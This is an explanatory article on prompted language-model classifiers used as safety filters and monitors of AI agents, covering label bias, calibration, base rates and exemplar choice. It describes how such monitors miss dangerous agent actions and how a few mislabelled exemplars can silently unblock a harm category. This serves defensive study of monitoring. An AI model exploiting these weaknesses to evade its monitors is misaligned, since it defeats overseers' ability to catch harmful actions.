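# Reliability of few-shot prompted classifiers used as safety monitors and filters

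## What a prompted safety classifier is and how its errors are counted

A prompted safety classifier is a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a content filter or an oversight monitor. The prompt contains a policy in ordinary prose, an item to judge (a forum post, a chat message, the log of what an AI agent did on a computer) and an instruction to answer with one of a few fixed words. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so the same model can still be used for other tasks. If the prompt also includes a handful of items labelled with the right answers, called exemplars, the classifier is few-shot. A classifier that works from instructions only is zero-shot.

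### From prompt to verdict

Here is a complete few-shot prompt, invented for illustration, for screening messages to a chat assistant.

```
Policy: Flag a message that asks for help getting into an account,
device or building without the owner's permission. Pass everything
else, including general questions about security and requests from
owners who have locked themselves out.
```

Labelled examples
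"I forgot the PIN on my own phone. How do I reset it?" = pass
"My ex changed her email password. How can I guess it?" = flag
"Why are short passwords easier to crack than long ones?" = pass
"Write a text that gets my boss to send me his login code." = flag

Item to judge
"My flatmate is away and I need a file on her laptop. How do I
get past the lock screen?"

Answer with one word, flag or pass:
```

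"Flag" and "pass" are the label words. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the zero-shot version formally. The prompt joins the instruction, policy and content into one text, and the model assigns a probability to each label given that text. A few-shot prompt adds the exemplars, and whoever writes it decides how many to include and which ones. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a tutorial for one of OpenAI's safety models, recommends four to six short exemplars. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of choosing exemplars, which they call random, prototypical and contextual.

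A language model turns this text into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose that after the final colon the model gives 0.60 to "flag" and 0.30 to "pass", with the last 0.10 scattered over things like "Flag" with a capital or a line break. The operator drops the scattered part and rescales:

score = P(flag) / (P(flag) + P(pass)) = 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67

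The operator flags an item if this score is above a chosen threshold. The flatmate message is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.8. Choosing the more probable label word is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5, but it doesn't let the operator make the classifier stricter or laxer later.

The model computes each probability from a raw number called a logit (z). The score is 1 / (1 + e^−(z_flag − z_pass)), so it depends only on the difference between the two logits. Anything in the prompt that favours the word "flag" regardless of the message therefore raises the scores of both harmless and harmful messages.

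In the other common format, the model writes out its reasoning before giving a score. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) used both formats with Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from 2025. All their prompts were zero-shot. The one-token prompts ended with an instruction to answer "1" or "0". In the reasoning prompt for judging an AI agent's transcript, the model had to give an integer from 0 to 100, where 0 to 25 meant clean behaviour and 75 to 100 meant clear evidence of side tasks, sabotage or evasion of oversight.

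Operators ask for a stated score because the token probability stops being informative once the model has reasoned. The reasoning has usually settled the answer by then, so the matching label word gets a probability near 1 whether the case was easy or close. Martin and Roger found that reasoning made the untrained model a much better classifier and that pooling several runs helped further, but the model has to generate a long text for each item instead of a single token. Sometimes the stated score is the only one available. The interface to gpt-5.4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2026, hides the label-word probabilities, so Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, could record only the model's verdict and stated confidence. For either kind of score, calibration (whether the score matches how often the model is right) is separate from whether the score ranks items correctly.

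### The alternatives, and why people prompt

A fine-tuned classifier is a model whose weights have been trained on labelled examples of the task. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which staff curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a fixed policy and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The classifier isn't given the policy text, so it has to infer the policy from the examples. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are fine-tuned classifiers that their makers release for general safety moderation. Some models combine fine-tuning with a prompted policy. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy a developer puts in the prompt.

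A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the long lists of internal numbers the model produces while processing a conversation. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum of those numbers. It doesn't need a second language model, and it adds almost no computation because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. However, the operator needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained theirs on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons.

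Prompting needs no such collection, which Martin and Roger give as the reason it is common. A new kind of misuse may have only three known cases, which is enough to write a paragraph of policy but far too few to train on. Prompted classifiers are also quick to revise. In OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), an early public account of the method, policy experts write a guideline and label a small set of items. GPT-4 then labels the same items from the guideline, without seeing the experts' answers, and where the labels differ, the experts look for ambiguity in the wording and fix it. OpenAI said this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. The experts use the labelled items to test the policy and do not put them in the prompt, so this is zero-shot classification with a small test set.

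Real policies are much longer than the one above. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. For every item, a prompted classifier has to process the policy again or reuse a stored computation of it. The slowdown can be modest. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, processed about 49 posts a minute with Bluesky's full policy in the prompt and about 61 with only the label descriptions.

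### Filters and monitors in use

A classifier can act as a filter, which blocks an item before it takes effect, or as a monitor, which flags it for someone to review later. The same prompt can serve either purpose. For example, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies, written as prompts, for both real-time filtering and offline analysis.

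Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as "prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models" that run alongside conversations, several at a time. Anthropic can respond to a detection by adding instructions to the main model's prompt, stopping the response in a narrow set of cases, or considering the detection when deciding whether to warn or ban an account. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner is the forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard, and both are fine-tuned models that are given the policy in their prompt. Safety Reasoner blocks unsafe images and video while they are being generated. Elsewhere, it checks outputs afterwards to keep responses fast. In some of OpenAI's launches, such checks used as much as 16% of total compute.

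The best-documented prompted filter is the one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) uses a template of written rules to judge the agent's riskier actions before they run. It mentions no exemplars. The classifier first gives a one-token yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the answer is yes, it judges the action again with reasoning. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the one-token pass flagged 8.5% of the benign ones, and adding the reasoning pass cut that to 0.4%. On 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, adding the reasoning pass raised the share let through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few actions, the true figure for the full system could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

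Anthropic made this mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The commands were designed to be clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to catch than deletions an overeager agent makes with only partial authorisation, but the relevant comparison for this product is with a tired human clicking "approve".

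OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents by running GPT-5.4 Thinking (2026) over their transcripts and sends serious cases to staff. Martin and Roger list this system among the prompted monitors. Developers' descriptions of all these systems focus on the policy and hardly mention exemplars, so there is strong evidence that companies use prompted classifiers but little that they use few-shot ones.

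### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A classifier with two possible verdicts can go wrong in two ways. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign items that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that it does not flag. These are often called the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Raising the threshold for flagging lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate.

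The figure that matters to a reviewer is precision, the share of flags that are correct. It depends on the base rate, the proportion of items that are harmful, as well as on the miss and false-alarm rates. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and a monitor has a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags 900 of the harmful conversations and 9,990 of the 999,000 benign ones, so about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would spend about 900 hours checking them, more than 800 of those on benign conversations.

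In general, with base rate b, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f,

precision = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

For a monitor that misses 10% of harmful items, the share of its flags that are right comes out as follows.

| Base rate | 10% false alarms | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

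If the base rate falls tenfold, the false alarm rate must also fall roughly tenfold to keep precision the same. Lowering the miss rate barely improves precision. In the example, if a monitor caught all 1,000 harmful conversations but still had a 1% false alarm rate, 9% of its flags would be correct.

Base rates as low as those in the table's lower rows occur in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI compares its detection problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to calculate how precision varies with the base rate when GPT-4.1 (2025) judges model outputs for hidden manipulative intentions.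 It finds that precision has already collapsed at a base rate of 5%.

Majumdar and colleagues offer a look at the effect in real posts, with the full Bluesky policy in the prompt and no exemplars. Of 1,000 random posts, their annotators judged 2.7% unsafe. Of 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own moderation had labelled, they judged 83.7% unsafe. Gemini 3.5 (2026) was right in 55% of its flags on the random posts and 88% on the labelled ones; for GPT-5.6 (2026) the figures were 31% and 87%. It looks as if both models did better on the second set. Working back from the published figures, though, Gemini 3.5 flagged roughly 1.5% of the benign random posts and about two thirds of the benign posts in the labelled set. Those were hard cases, posts that Bluesky's system had already taken for violations, and the model took most of them for violations too. Its precision was high because there was so little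 benign material to be wrong about. (The random sample held only 27 or so unsafe posts, so its percentages are rough.)

### Why very low false-alarm rates matter most

Many test sets are half harmful and half benign because, as Hu points out, a test with only harmful items rewards a model that flags everything. But accuracy on a balanced set treats false alarms and misses as equally serious and equally frequent, and in real traffic benign items may outnumber harmful ones a thousand to one. In Hu's zero-shot test on seven safety benchmarks, Gemma-2-9B (2024) and gpt-4.1-mini (2025) were about equally accurate, at 83% and 85%. However, Gemma had a false-alarm rate of 27% and a miss rate of 7.5%, while gpt-4.1-mini had a false-alarm rate of 6% and a miss rate of 25%. As a monitor over a million conversations, Gemma would raise more false alarms than reviewers could handle. Neither false-alarm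 rate would carry over exactly, since several of these benchmarks include benign items chosen to look harmful, and ordinary traffic is mostly easier to classify.

Accuracy on real traffic is also a poor guide. A monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on the million conversations, more accurate than the one that caught 900 harmful ones.

Researchers often report AUROC instead, which is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on the base rate or on any one threshold, so it is useful for comparing models, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody could use in practice. For example, two monitors can both have an AUROC of 0.75 but catch very different shares of the harmful items at a 1% false-alarm rate. Monitor A scores half the harmful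 items above every benign item and mixes the other half evenly with the benign ones, so it catches about 50%. Monitor B scores every harmful item above the lower half of the benign items but cannot distinguish harmful items from the upper half, so it catches about 2%.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore measure the area under the same curve (harmful items caught, plotted against false alarms) only between false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 10%. They use a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They prefer this area to the catch rate at one chosen false-alarm rate, which they found too noisy. Martin and Roger use the same measure for their stronger classifiers. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of predictive monitoring, instead requires that at least 70% of flags be right and no more than 25% of bad cases be missed, assuming a base rate of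 8%. Even a monitor that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate below 4% to meet this standard. None of the models in the benchmark met it.

Systems in production run far below that. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its trained filter against weapons-related requests, which combines a probe with a fine-tuned classifier, refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's prompted monitor of its coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months and tens of millions of transcripts, many of them from staged misbehaviour. That is at most one alert per 10,000 transcripts, so the false-alarm rate at that severity can hardly be higher. The miss rate is much harder to measure, because someone would have to find the harmful transcripts that the monitor missed.

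## How label words and instruction wording shift the verdict

Label bias is a preference for one label word that doesn't come from the item being classified. In a classifier with two label words, it has the same effect as an unintended change of threshold. Suppose a harmless message would score 0.30 without label bias, and something in the prompt adds 1 to the logit for "flag". The score rises to 0.54, which crosses a threshold of 0.5, and the message about the flatmate's laptop rises from 0.67 to 0.85. All other scores rise too, so false alarms become more common and misses become rarer. A bias towards "pass" has the opposite effect.

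### Three sources of label bias

A verdict depends on the label words, the rest of the prompt and the text of the item. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes one kind of bias for each.

Vanilla-label bias is a model's preference for a particular label word regardless of the input. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 (2020) zero-shot on 14 topics that appeared equally often, and it answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist". It tended to choose topics more often when their names were common on the web. Label length also matters, according to *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). The probability of a multi-token label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so "not harmful" tends to get a lower probability than "harmful" just because it is longer.

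Context-label bias comes from the rest of the prompt, including its template and exemplars. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured the label that most of the exemplars carried, and also the label nearest the end of the prompt. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B (2024). They gave the model four exemplars and had it judge, "Yes" or "No", whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. They changed only the exemplars and kept the same 200 answers. With one or two "Yes" exemplars, the model accepted 55% to 58% of the answers, close to the 56.5% in the human reference labels. With three, it accepted 86%, wrongly accepting 66 answers and wrongly rejecting 7.

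The opposite skew, with three "No" exemplars out of four, hardly changed anything. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to the model's existing bias towards "Yes", which the "Yes" exemplars strengthened but the "No" exemplars had to overcome. The size of the jump is uncertain because only one set of exemplars was skewed towards "Yes", and it also had a different mix of question types. But a second dataset showed the same pattern, with 83% accepted compared with a human rate of 63.5%. A filter whose exemplars are mostly harmless could likewise pass too much.

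Fei and colleagues were the first to isolate domain-label bias, a bias towards certain labels that comes from the subject matter of the text. In their example, a model decides from medical notes whether a patient is "sick" or "healthy". Medical vocabulary mostly appears in texts about ill people, so even a healthy patient's notes pull the model towards "sick".

To measure this, they replaced the item with random words, which have no meaning as a text. They used GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, and a dataset of tweets for detecting hatred of immigrants or women. Given random English words, GPT-J had no preference between "hate" and "neutral". Given random words from the tweets, it put 0.95 on "hate" and 0.05 on "neutral". These two numbers are the model's prior, the probabilities it gives the labels when the item contains no real evidence. Fei and colleagues define the amount of domain-label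 bias as half the sum of the differences between the two sets of priors:

bias = ½ Σ |P(label | random English words) − P(label | random words from the dataset)|

If the English words each gave exactly 0.5, the bias here would be ½ × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J labelled most of the real tweets "hate" and had a macro-F1 of 32.8 out of 100. (F1 combines the precision for a class with the share of that class found, and macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes.) A program that always answered "hate" would score about 33 on a balanced set.

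Adding exemplars didn't fix the problem. On three tweet tasks (hate, irony and offensive language), GPT-3's average macro-F1 was 51.5 with no exemplars, 47.4 with eight and 48.0 with sixteen. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than smaller ones on tasks with a large domain-label bias. A written instruction raised GPT-3's eight-exemplar score only from 47.4 to 47.7, but it raised the score of text-davinci-002 (2022), a version trained to follow instructions, from 58.5 to 64.1.

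These results matter for safety filters because detection tasks, such as finding hate speech, had the largest domain-label bias among the 24 datasets. Fei and colleagues suggest that some of the measured bias could come from test sets that include harmless items chosen to look hateful. But a filter for an immigration forum, for example, would still regularly have to classify harmless posts that contain charged words.

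### Dividing out the prior

Zhao and colleagues call their correction contextual calibration. They compare it to zeroing a scale before use and distinguish it from statistical calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. The operator replaces the item in the prompt with a content-free string such as "N/A" and records the probability the model gives each label as that label's prior. An unbiased model would give every label the same probability, but in one of their examples, a film-review prompt with two exemplars, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. For each real item, the operator then divides each label's probability by its prior and picks the label with the largest result.

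Division is the right operation if the model's probability for a label is proportional to the prior for that label times the support that the item gives it. A content-free item supports all labels equally, so the output is the prior alone. Dividing a real item's probabilities by the prior then leaves only the item's support. With two labels, the corrected classifier flags an item when

P(flag | item) / prior(flag) > P(pass | item) / prior(pass)

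The two probabilities add up to 1, and so do the two priors, so this is the same as

P(flag | item) > prior(flag)

The threshold moves from 0.5 to the score the model gives an empty item. Zhao and colleagues found that, with one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave too many reviews a high "Positive" score, but it was 94% accurate when the threshold was raised to 0.68.

Contextual calibration can't change a two-label classifier's AUROC, because it keeps the items in the same order. An operator who has already chosen a threshold using labelled items from real traffic gains nothing from calibration, since that threshold already allows for any constant bias. The correction is useful when there are no labelled items to spare, or when the system takes the more probable label word. The gains could then be large. On a zero-shot test with four news topics, the largest GPT-3's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9%.

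But "N/A" has no subject matter, so the method can't measure domain-label bias. On the hate-speech tweets, with eight exemplars, it raised GPT-J's macro-F1 only from 32.8 to 36.4. Fei and colleagues' alternative, domain-context calibration, replaces "N/A" with random words from the items the classifier has to judge. The operator draws as many words as an average item contains, records the label probabilities, repeats this 20 times and takes the average:

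prior(label) = (1/20) Σ P(label | random text j, prompt)

The division is the same as before. For example, GPT-J might give a tweet 0.90 for "hate" and 0.10 for "neutral", where the priors from the random words are 0.95 and 0.05.

hate: 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.95

neutral: 0.10 / 0.05 = 2.0

After the corrected probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, "hate" gets 0.32, so the verdict flips to "neutral". The tweet had looked like a confident detection, but the model rated it slightly less hateful than a jumble of words from the same dataset.

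This raised GPT-J's macro-F1 on the hate-speech tweets to 61.2. On the three tweet tasks together, GPT-3 scored 61.4, 61.8 and 63.1 with zero, eight and sixteen exemplars, gaining 10 to 15 points each time. Contextual calibration gave 36.2, 49.8 and 49.8, so it lowered the score sharply when there were no exemplars.

About 50 unlabelled texts were enough for a stable estimate, and the operator needs to do the 20 extra runs only once per prompt, though a new policy or set of exemplars requires a new estimate. The harder requirement is access to the label words' probabilities, which some interfaces hide. The correction also has little effect when a monitor reasons first and is nearly certain of its label word by the end.

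### When the correction overshoots

Both methods assume that the stand-in text is neutral. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where it isn't. One of the paper's tests asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If "N/A" fills both slots, the two texts match, so the model tends to predict that the answer is there. Calibration then corrects for a bias that doesn't exist on real items. PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, was 81.2% accurate on this test with one exemplar per class. Contextual calibration cut that to 56.9% and domain-context calibration to 65.6%. Many safety monitors also judge two texts together, such as a request and its reply, or an agent's task and its actions, so calibrating them with these methods could cause the same error.

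Domain-context calibration is also weak because subject matter can be real evidence. Suppose most posts in a queue are abusive because users have already reported them. Random words from the queue will include many slurs, so a prior of 0.95 for "hate" will partly reflect how abusive the queue really is. The correction would still clear a post that scored 0.90, by the same arithmetic as in the example above. Finding out which situation applies requires a small labelled sample.

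Zhou and colleagues' own method, batch calibration, estimates the prior from the model's average output on real, unlabelled items instead of artificial text, and about ten items are enough. Over 13 language tasks with one exemplar per class, it raised PaLM 2-S's average from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered the average to 62.4% and domain-context calibration to 65.0%.

Batch calibration could work very badly in a safety monitor, however. It subtracts the average log-probability of each label, so a two-label classifier flags an item when it looks more harmful than the average item. That is reasonable if harmful items are common. If only one item in a thousand is harmful, the average is set almost entirely by benign items, and roughly half of them will be flagged. None of the 13 tasks had a class nearly that rare. Zhou and colleagues also offer a version in which the operator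 uses labelled data to set the strength of the correction, from none to more than full. Anyone with enough labelled data to do that for a two-label monitor can set the flagging threshold directly.

### How far the problem persists

The corrections date from 2021 to 2023, and most of these numbers come from models released between 2020 and 2023. Later studies found that label bias is smaller in larger and better-trained models but is still present.

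In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested ten models from 2023 on 279 tasks, with zero to sixteen exemplars. Half of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning they had extra training to follow requests. The main measure is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across classes, divided by its overall accuracy. It was at least 0.6 with zero or two exemplars and about 0.4 with eight, and adding more made little difference. For a balanced two-class task with 70% accuracy, a value of 0.4 means 98% accuracy on one class and 42% on the other. If "harmful" were the favoured class, a filter with these accuracies would miss 2% of harmful items and flag 58% of benign ones.

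The older corrections did poorly on the instruction-tuned models. Contextual calibration made their label bias substantially worse, and domain-context calibration mostly failed to help once the prompt held eight or more exemplars. Reif and Schwartz did better by estimating the bias from the model's predictions on the exemplars, which needs no unlabelled data, but considerable bias remained. Few-shot monitors today are all instruction-tuned, so there is little reason to use either of the older methods without testing it first.

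*RBCorr* (2026) reports few-shot results for newer models, including Gemma3-27B (2025). All leaned moderately towards "No" on yes-or-no questions. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where the labels were numbers, most leaned strongly towards "1", and Llama-3.1-8B never answered "2". Larger and instruction-tuned versions usually leaned less. A lean towards "No" would make a monitor prompted with "Is this harmful?" miss more harmful content.

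The preferred label varies between models, however. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) put zero-shot yes-or-no questions to 29 models, most of them open-weight. A typical question states that someone will probably be at a party and asks whether they might be. Most models had a fixed preference, some for "Yes" and some for "No". Hasan and colleagues measure each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and those whose correct answer is "No", and use the lower figure as its score. A model that always answers "Yes" therefore gets zero. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance on this score. They conclude that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models can still have extreme label preferences.

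In the same test, questions that meant the same thing but worded a negation differently, such as "incorrect" and "not correct", differed in accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. The questions were logic puzzles rather than moderation decisions, and a blatant threat gives a model much stronger evidence than a puzzle about "probably" does. Label bias should matter most for borderline items, where the evidence is weak. Still, a policy author can easily avoid the risk by asking whether a message is harmful rather than whether it is not safe.

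A preference measured with one prompt may not appear with another. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) looked at opinion questions on which four models kept giving the same answer although many answers were plausible. When the researchers recast the scenario, only about a quarter of these strong preferences remained. If label preferences behave the same way, an operator can't measure a model's bias once and reuse the correction for every policy.

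### Swapped letters and reworded policies

Using label words with no connection to the subject can avoid domain-label bias. Fei and colleagues tried this on the hate-speech tweets with GPT-J and eight exemplars. Replacing "neutral" and "hate" with "X" and "Y" removed the bias and improved the uncorrected results. But after domain-context calibration, the original words gave the best results of all, because they had helped convey the task to the model as well as biasing it.

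Meaningless labels can also bias the verdict, as Hu's tests on the Safety-Flag benchmark show. The standard prompt is zero-shot and asks the model to answer "A" to flag an item or "B" to leave it. Hu tested four small open-weight models from 2024 on three sets of about 200 items: XSTest (harmless prompts that sound dangerous, mixed with dangerous ones), Ethics (everyday moral judgements) and WildGuard (prompts that include attempts to trick a model). One change swapped the letters, so that "B" meant flag, and the other reworded the policy but kept the letters the same. Each cell below gives the false-alarm rate and then the miss rate, in per cent.

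| Model | Test set | Original prompt | Letters swapped | Policy reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest | 97 / 0 | 33 / 3 | 49 / 1 |
| | Ethics | 100 / 0 | 42 / 17 | 93 / 3 |
| | WildGuard | 68 / 21 | 36 / 12 | 45 / 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest | 21 / 0 | 16 / 3 | 24 / 0 |
| | Ethics | 12 / 47 | 20 / 25 | 12 / 51 |
| | WildGuard | 12 / 27 | 6 / 33 | 13 / 30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | XSTest | 34 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 35 / 0 |
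| | Ethics | 26 / 6 | 4 / 46 | 30 / 6 |
| | WildGuard | 25 / 12 | 6 / 30 | 30 / 7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | XSTest | 9 / 16 | 5 / 25 | 14 / 4 |
| | Ethics | 3 / 80 | 73 / 2 | 6 / 50 |
| | WildGuard | 5 / 33 | 31 / 9 | 17 / 24 |

Hu examines whether a model's errors are mostly false alarms or mostly misses, and whether that changes with the label letters or the policy wording. Swapping the label letters changed which error was more common in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, all of them with Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B. The most extreme case was OLMo on the Ethics items, where it missed 80% of the harmful items when "A" meant flag, but missed 2% and flagged 73% of the benign ones when "B" did. Rewording the policy changed the more common error in only one combination, OLMo on XSTest, and the changes there were fairly small.

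Rewording the instructions can change a model's error rates substantially even when the model keeps erring in the same direction. Llama still erred towards false alarms on XSTest after the rewording, but its false-alarm rate fell from 97% to 49%. OLMo still erred towards misses on Ethics, but its miss rate fell from 80% to 50%. For a monitor that must stay within a fixed number of false alarms, changes of this size matter as much as a reversal. For Qwen and Gemma, rewording moved no rate by more than about five points.

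An operator could remove a constant letter preference, using twice the compute, by running each item under both letterings and averaging the difference between the logits for "flag" and "pass". A fixed preference for "A" raises the difference under one lettering and lowers it by the same amount under the other, so it cancels out. But the table suggests that the letters do more than shift the threshold. On WildGuard, Llama made fewer errors of both kinds after the swap, which no change of threshold could achieve. Averaging would not remove any bias beyond the constant part.

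Larger commercial models may be less erratic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels et al. (2026) used Gemini 2.5 (2025) Flash Lite, Flash and Pro to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They started with a prompt that colleagues had written, and wrote eight more with varying amounts of detail and instruction. They mention no exemplars. In some prompts they added instructions to fix mistakes they had found in the existing classifiers' output. Other prompts were much simpler than the original.

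None of the eight rewritten prompts had both a lower false-alarm rate and a lower miss rate than the original. For each model, the nine prompts lay roughly along a straight line, with fewer false alarms at one end and fewer misses at the other. Kramár and colleagues saw no significant improvement and kept the original prompt. These classifiers return a verdict without a score, so they have no threshold to adjust, and rewriting the instructions was in effect a clumsy substitute.

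Testing eight handwritten prompts for one kind of misuse can't rule out a better one. The original may already have been good, and a worse one would presumably have left more room for improvement. But the result is a reason to be careful with the usual way of fixing a prompted monitor, which is to collect its false alarms and add a sentence to the policy for each. This may well remove the false alarms, but the operator won't notice the extra misses unless they also test the new prompt on harmful items.

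## What the labelled examples in the prompt contribute

An operator can change the labelled examples in a prompt as well as the wording of the policy. The examples can show a model the format of the answer, the range of inputs to expect, the proportion of each class, and the boundary the policy sets between classes. In the invented prompt about locked phones and passwords, each example ends in a single lower-case label word, which shows the format. All four are short messages to a chat assistant, which shows the range of inputs. Two are labelled "flag" and two "pass", which misleadingly suggests an even split, since nearly all real messages would be harmless. The contrast between someone's own phone and an ex's email account shows that the verdict depends on permission.

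Showing the model the output format matters least for a monitor that compares the probabilities of two label words, because the operator discards all other output. The proportion of examples with each label mostly acts as a bias. Ahmad and colleagues found that a model accepted far too many answers when three of its four examples were labelled "Yes". The main reasons to include examples are therefore to show the range of inputs and where the policy draws the line. Even good examples don't remove the bias that comes from an item's subject matter.

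### Wrong labels and unrepresentative examples

Early evidence suggested that labelled examples do little to convey where the line between categories falls. Sewon Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that giving the examples random labels reduced accuracy only slightly on classification tasks. The models apparently used the examples to learn the format, the kind of text and the available labels, and relied on their training to decide which label fitted. A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues found that larger models do follow flipped labels. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as inferring a new task from the prompt.

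The results for random and flipped labels are compatible because random labels contain no pattern for a model to learn, while flipped labels contain one that a capable enough model will learn. A model that can learn an unusual policy from a few exemplars can also learn a labelling mistake from them.

Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) ran the closest test of a mislabelled safety exemplar in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*. They wanted to let users unblock a kind of content that those users didn't mind, so they gave Llama-3.1-8B (2024) a few toxic comments labelled "benign". The prompt also held up to 128 correctly labelled exemplars of spam, negative film reviews and harmless texts. When there were few of these, one or two relabelled comments were enough to unblock toxic comments in general. With more correctly labelled exemplars, the effect of one or two faded, but four or more relabelled comments still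 worked reliably. The prompt contained no correctly labelled toxic comments, which would presumably have weakened the effect.

Many few-shot prompts have only four to eight exemplars, so one wrong label could make the classifier miss a whole category of harm, and the operator might not notice. Zhang and colleagues found that the relabelled comments also reduced false alarms in the categories that were still blocked, so someone who tracks only false alarms would think the classifier had improved.

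Correctly labelled exemplars can also reduce accuracy if they are unrepresentative. Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 exemplars for judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. They then rewrote exemplars with negations, such as "I can't say" in place of "I can say", and updated the labels to match. Rewriting all 32 lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-7B (2023) on ordinary reviews from 96.4% to 56.9%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing exemplars with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", reduced accuracy much less, so the negated exemplars were misleading the models. The negated exemplars had almost no effect on the largest versions of Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5, both from 2026.

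Policy authors could easily make this mistake, because the cases that seem most worth showing are the tricky ones. A small model that sees only harmless messages that sound dangerous, and dangerous ones that sound harmless, might learn to distrust the obvious reading. Qiu and colleagues define an exemplar's usefulness in a way that an operator can measure on a labelled test set:

usefulness = error rate without the exemplar − error rate with it

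An example with a negative value makes the classifier worse, even if its label is correct. For a monitor, it makes sense to calculate the value separately for false alarms and misses.

### How much exemplars add on YouTube titles

*Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared zero-shot and few-shot moderation. Four models labelled YouTube videos "Harmful" or "Harmless" from their titles alone. The set had 3,000 videos, half in each class. The few-shot prompts held 8 to 14 exemplars, which a program chose separately for each title. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the number of exemplars that worked best.

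| Model | Zero-shot | Best few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 65 | 71 (14 exemplars) |
| Llama2-13B (2023) | 69 | 71 (12 exemplars) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (2023) | 70 | 78 (14 exemplars) |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 69 | 79 (12 exemplars) |

GPT-4o-mini was about as accurate with 8 exemplars (78.2%) as with 14 (78.1%). With 14 exemplars, adding the video's thumbnail image raised its accuracy to 80%, while adding a machine-written caption of the thumbnail lowered it to about 74%.

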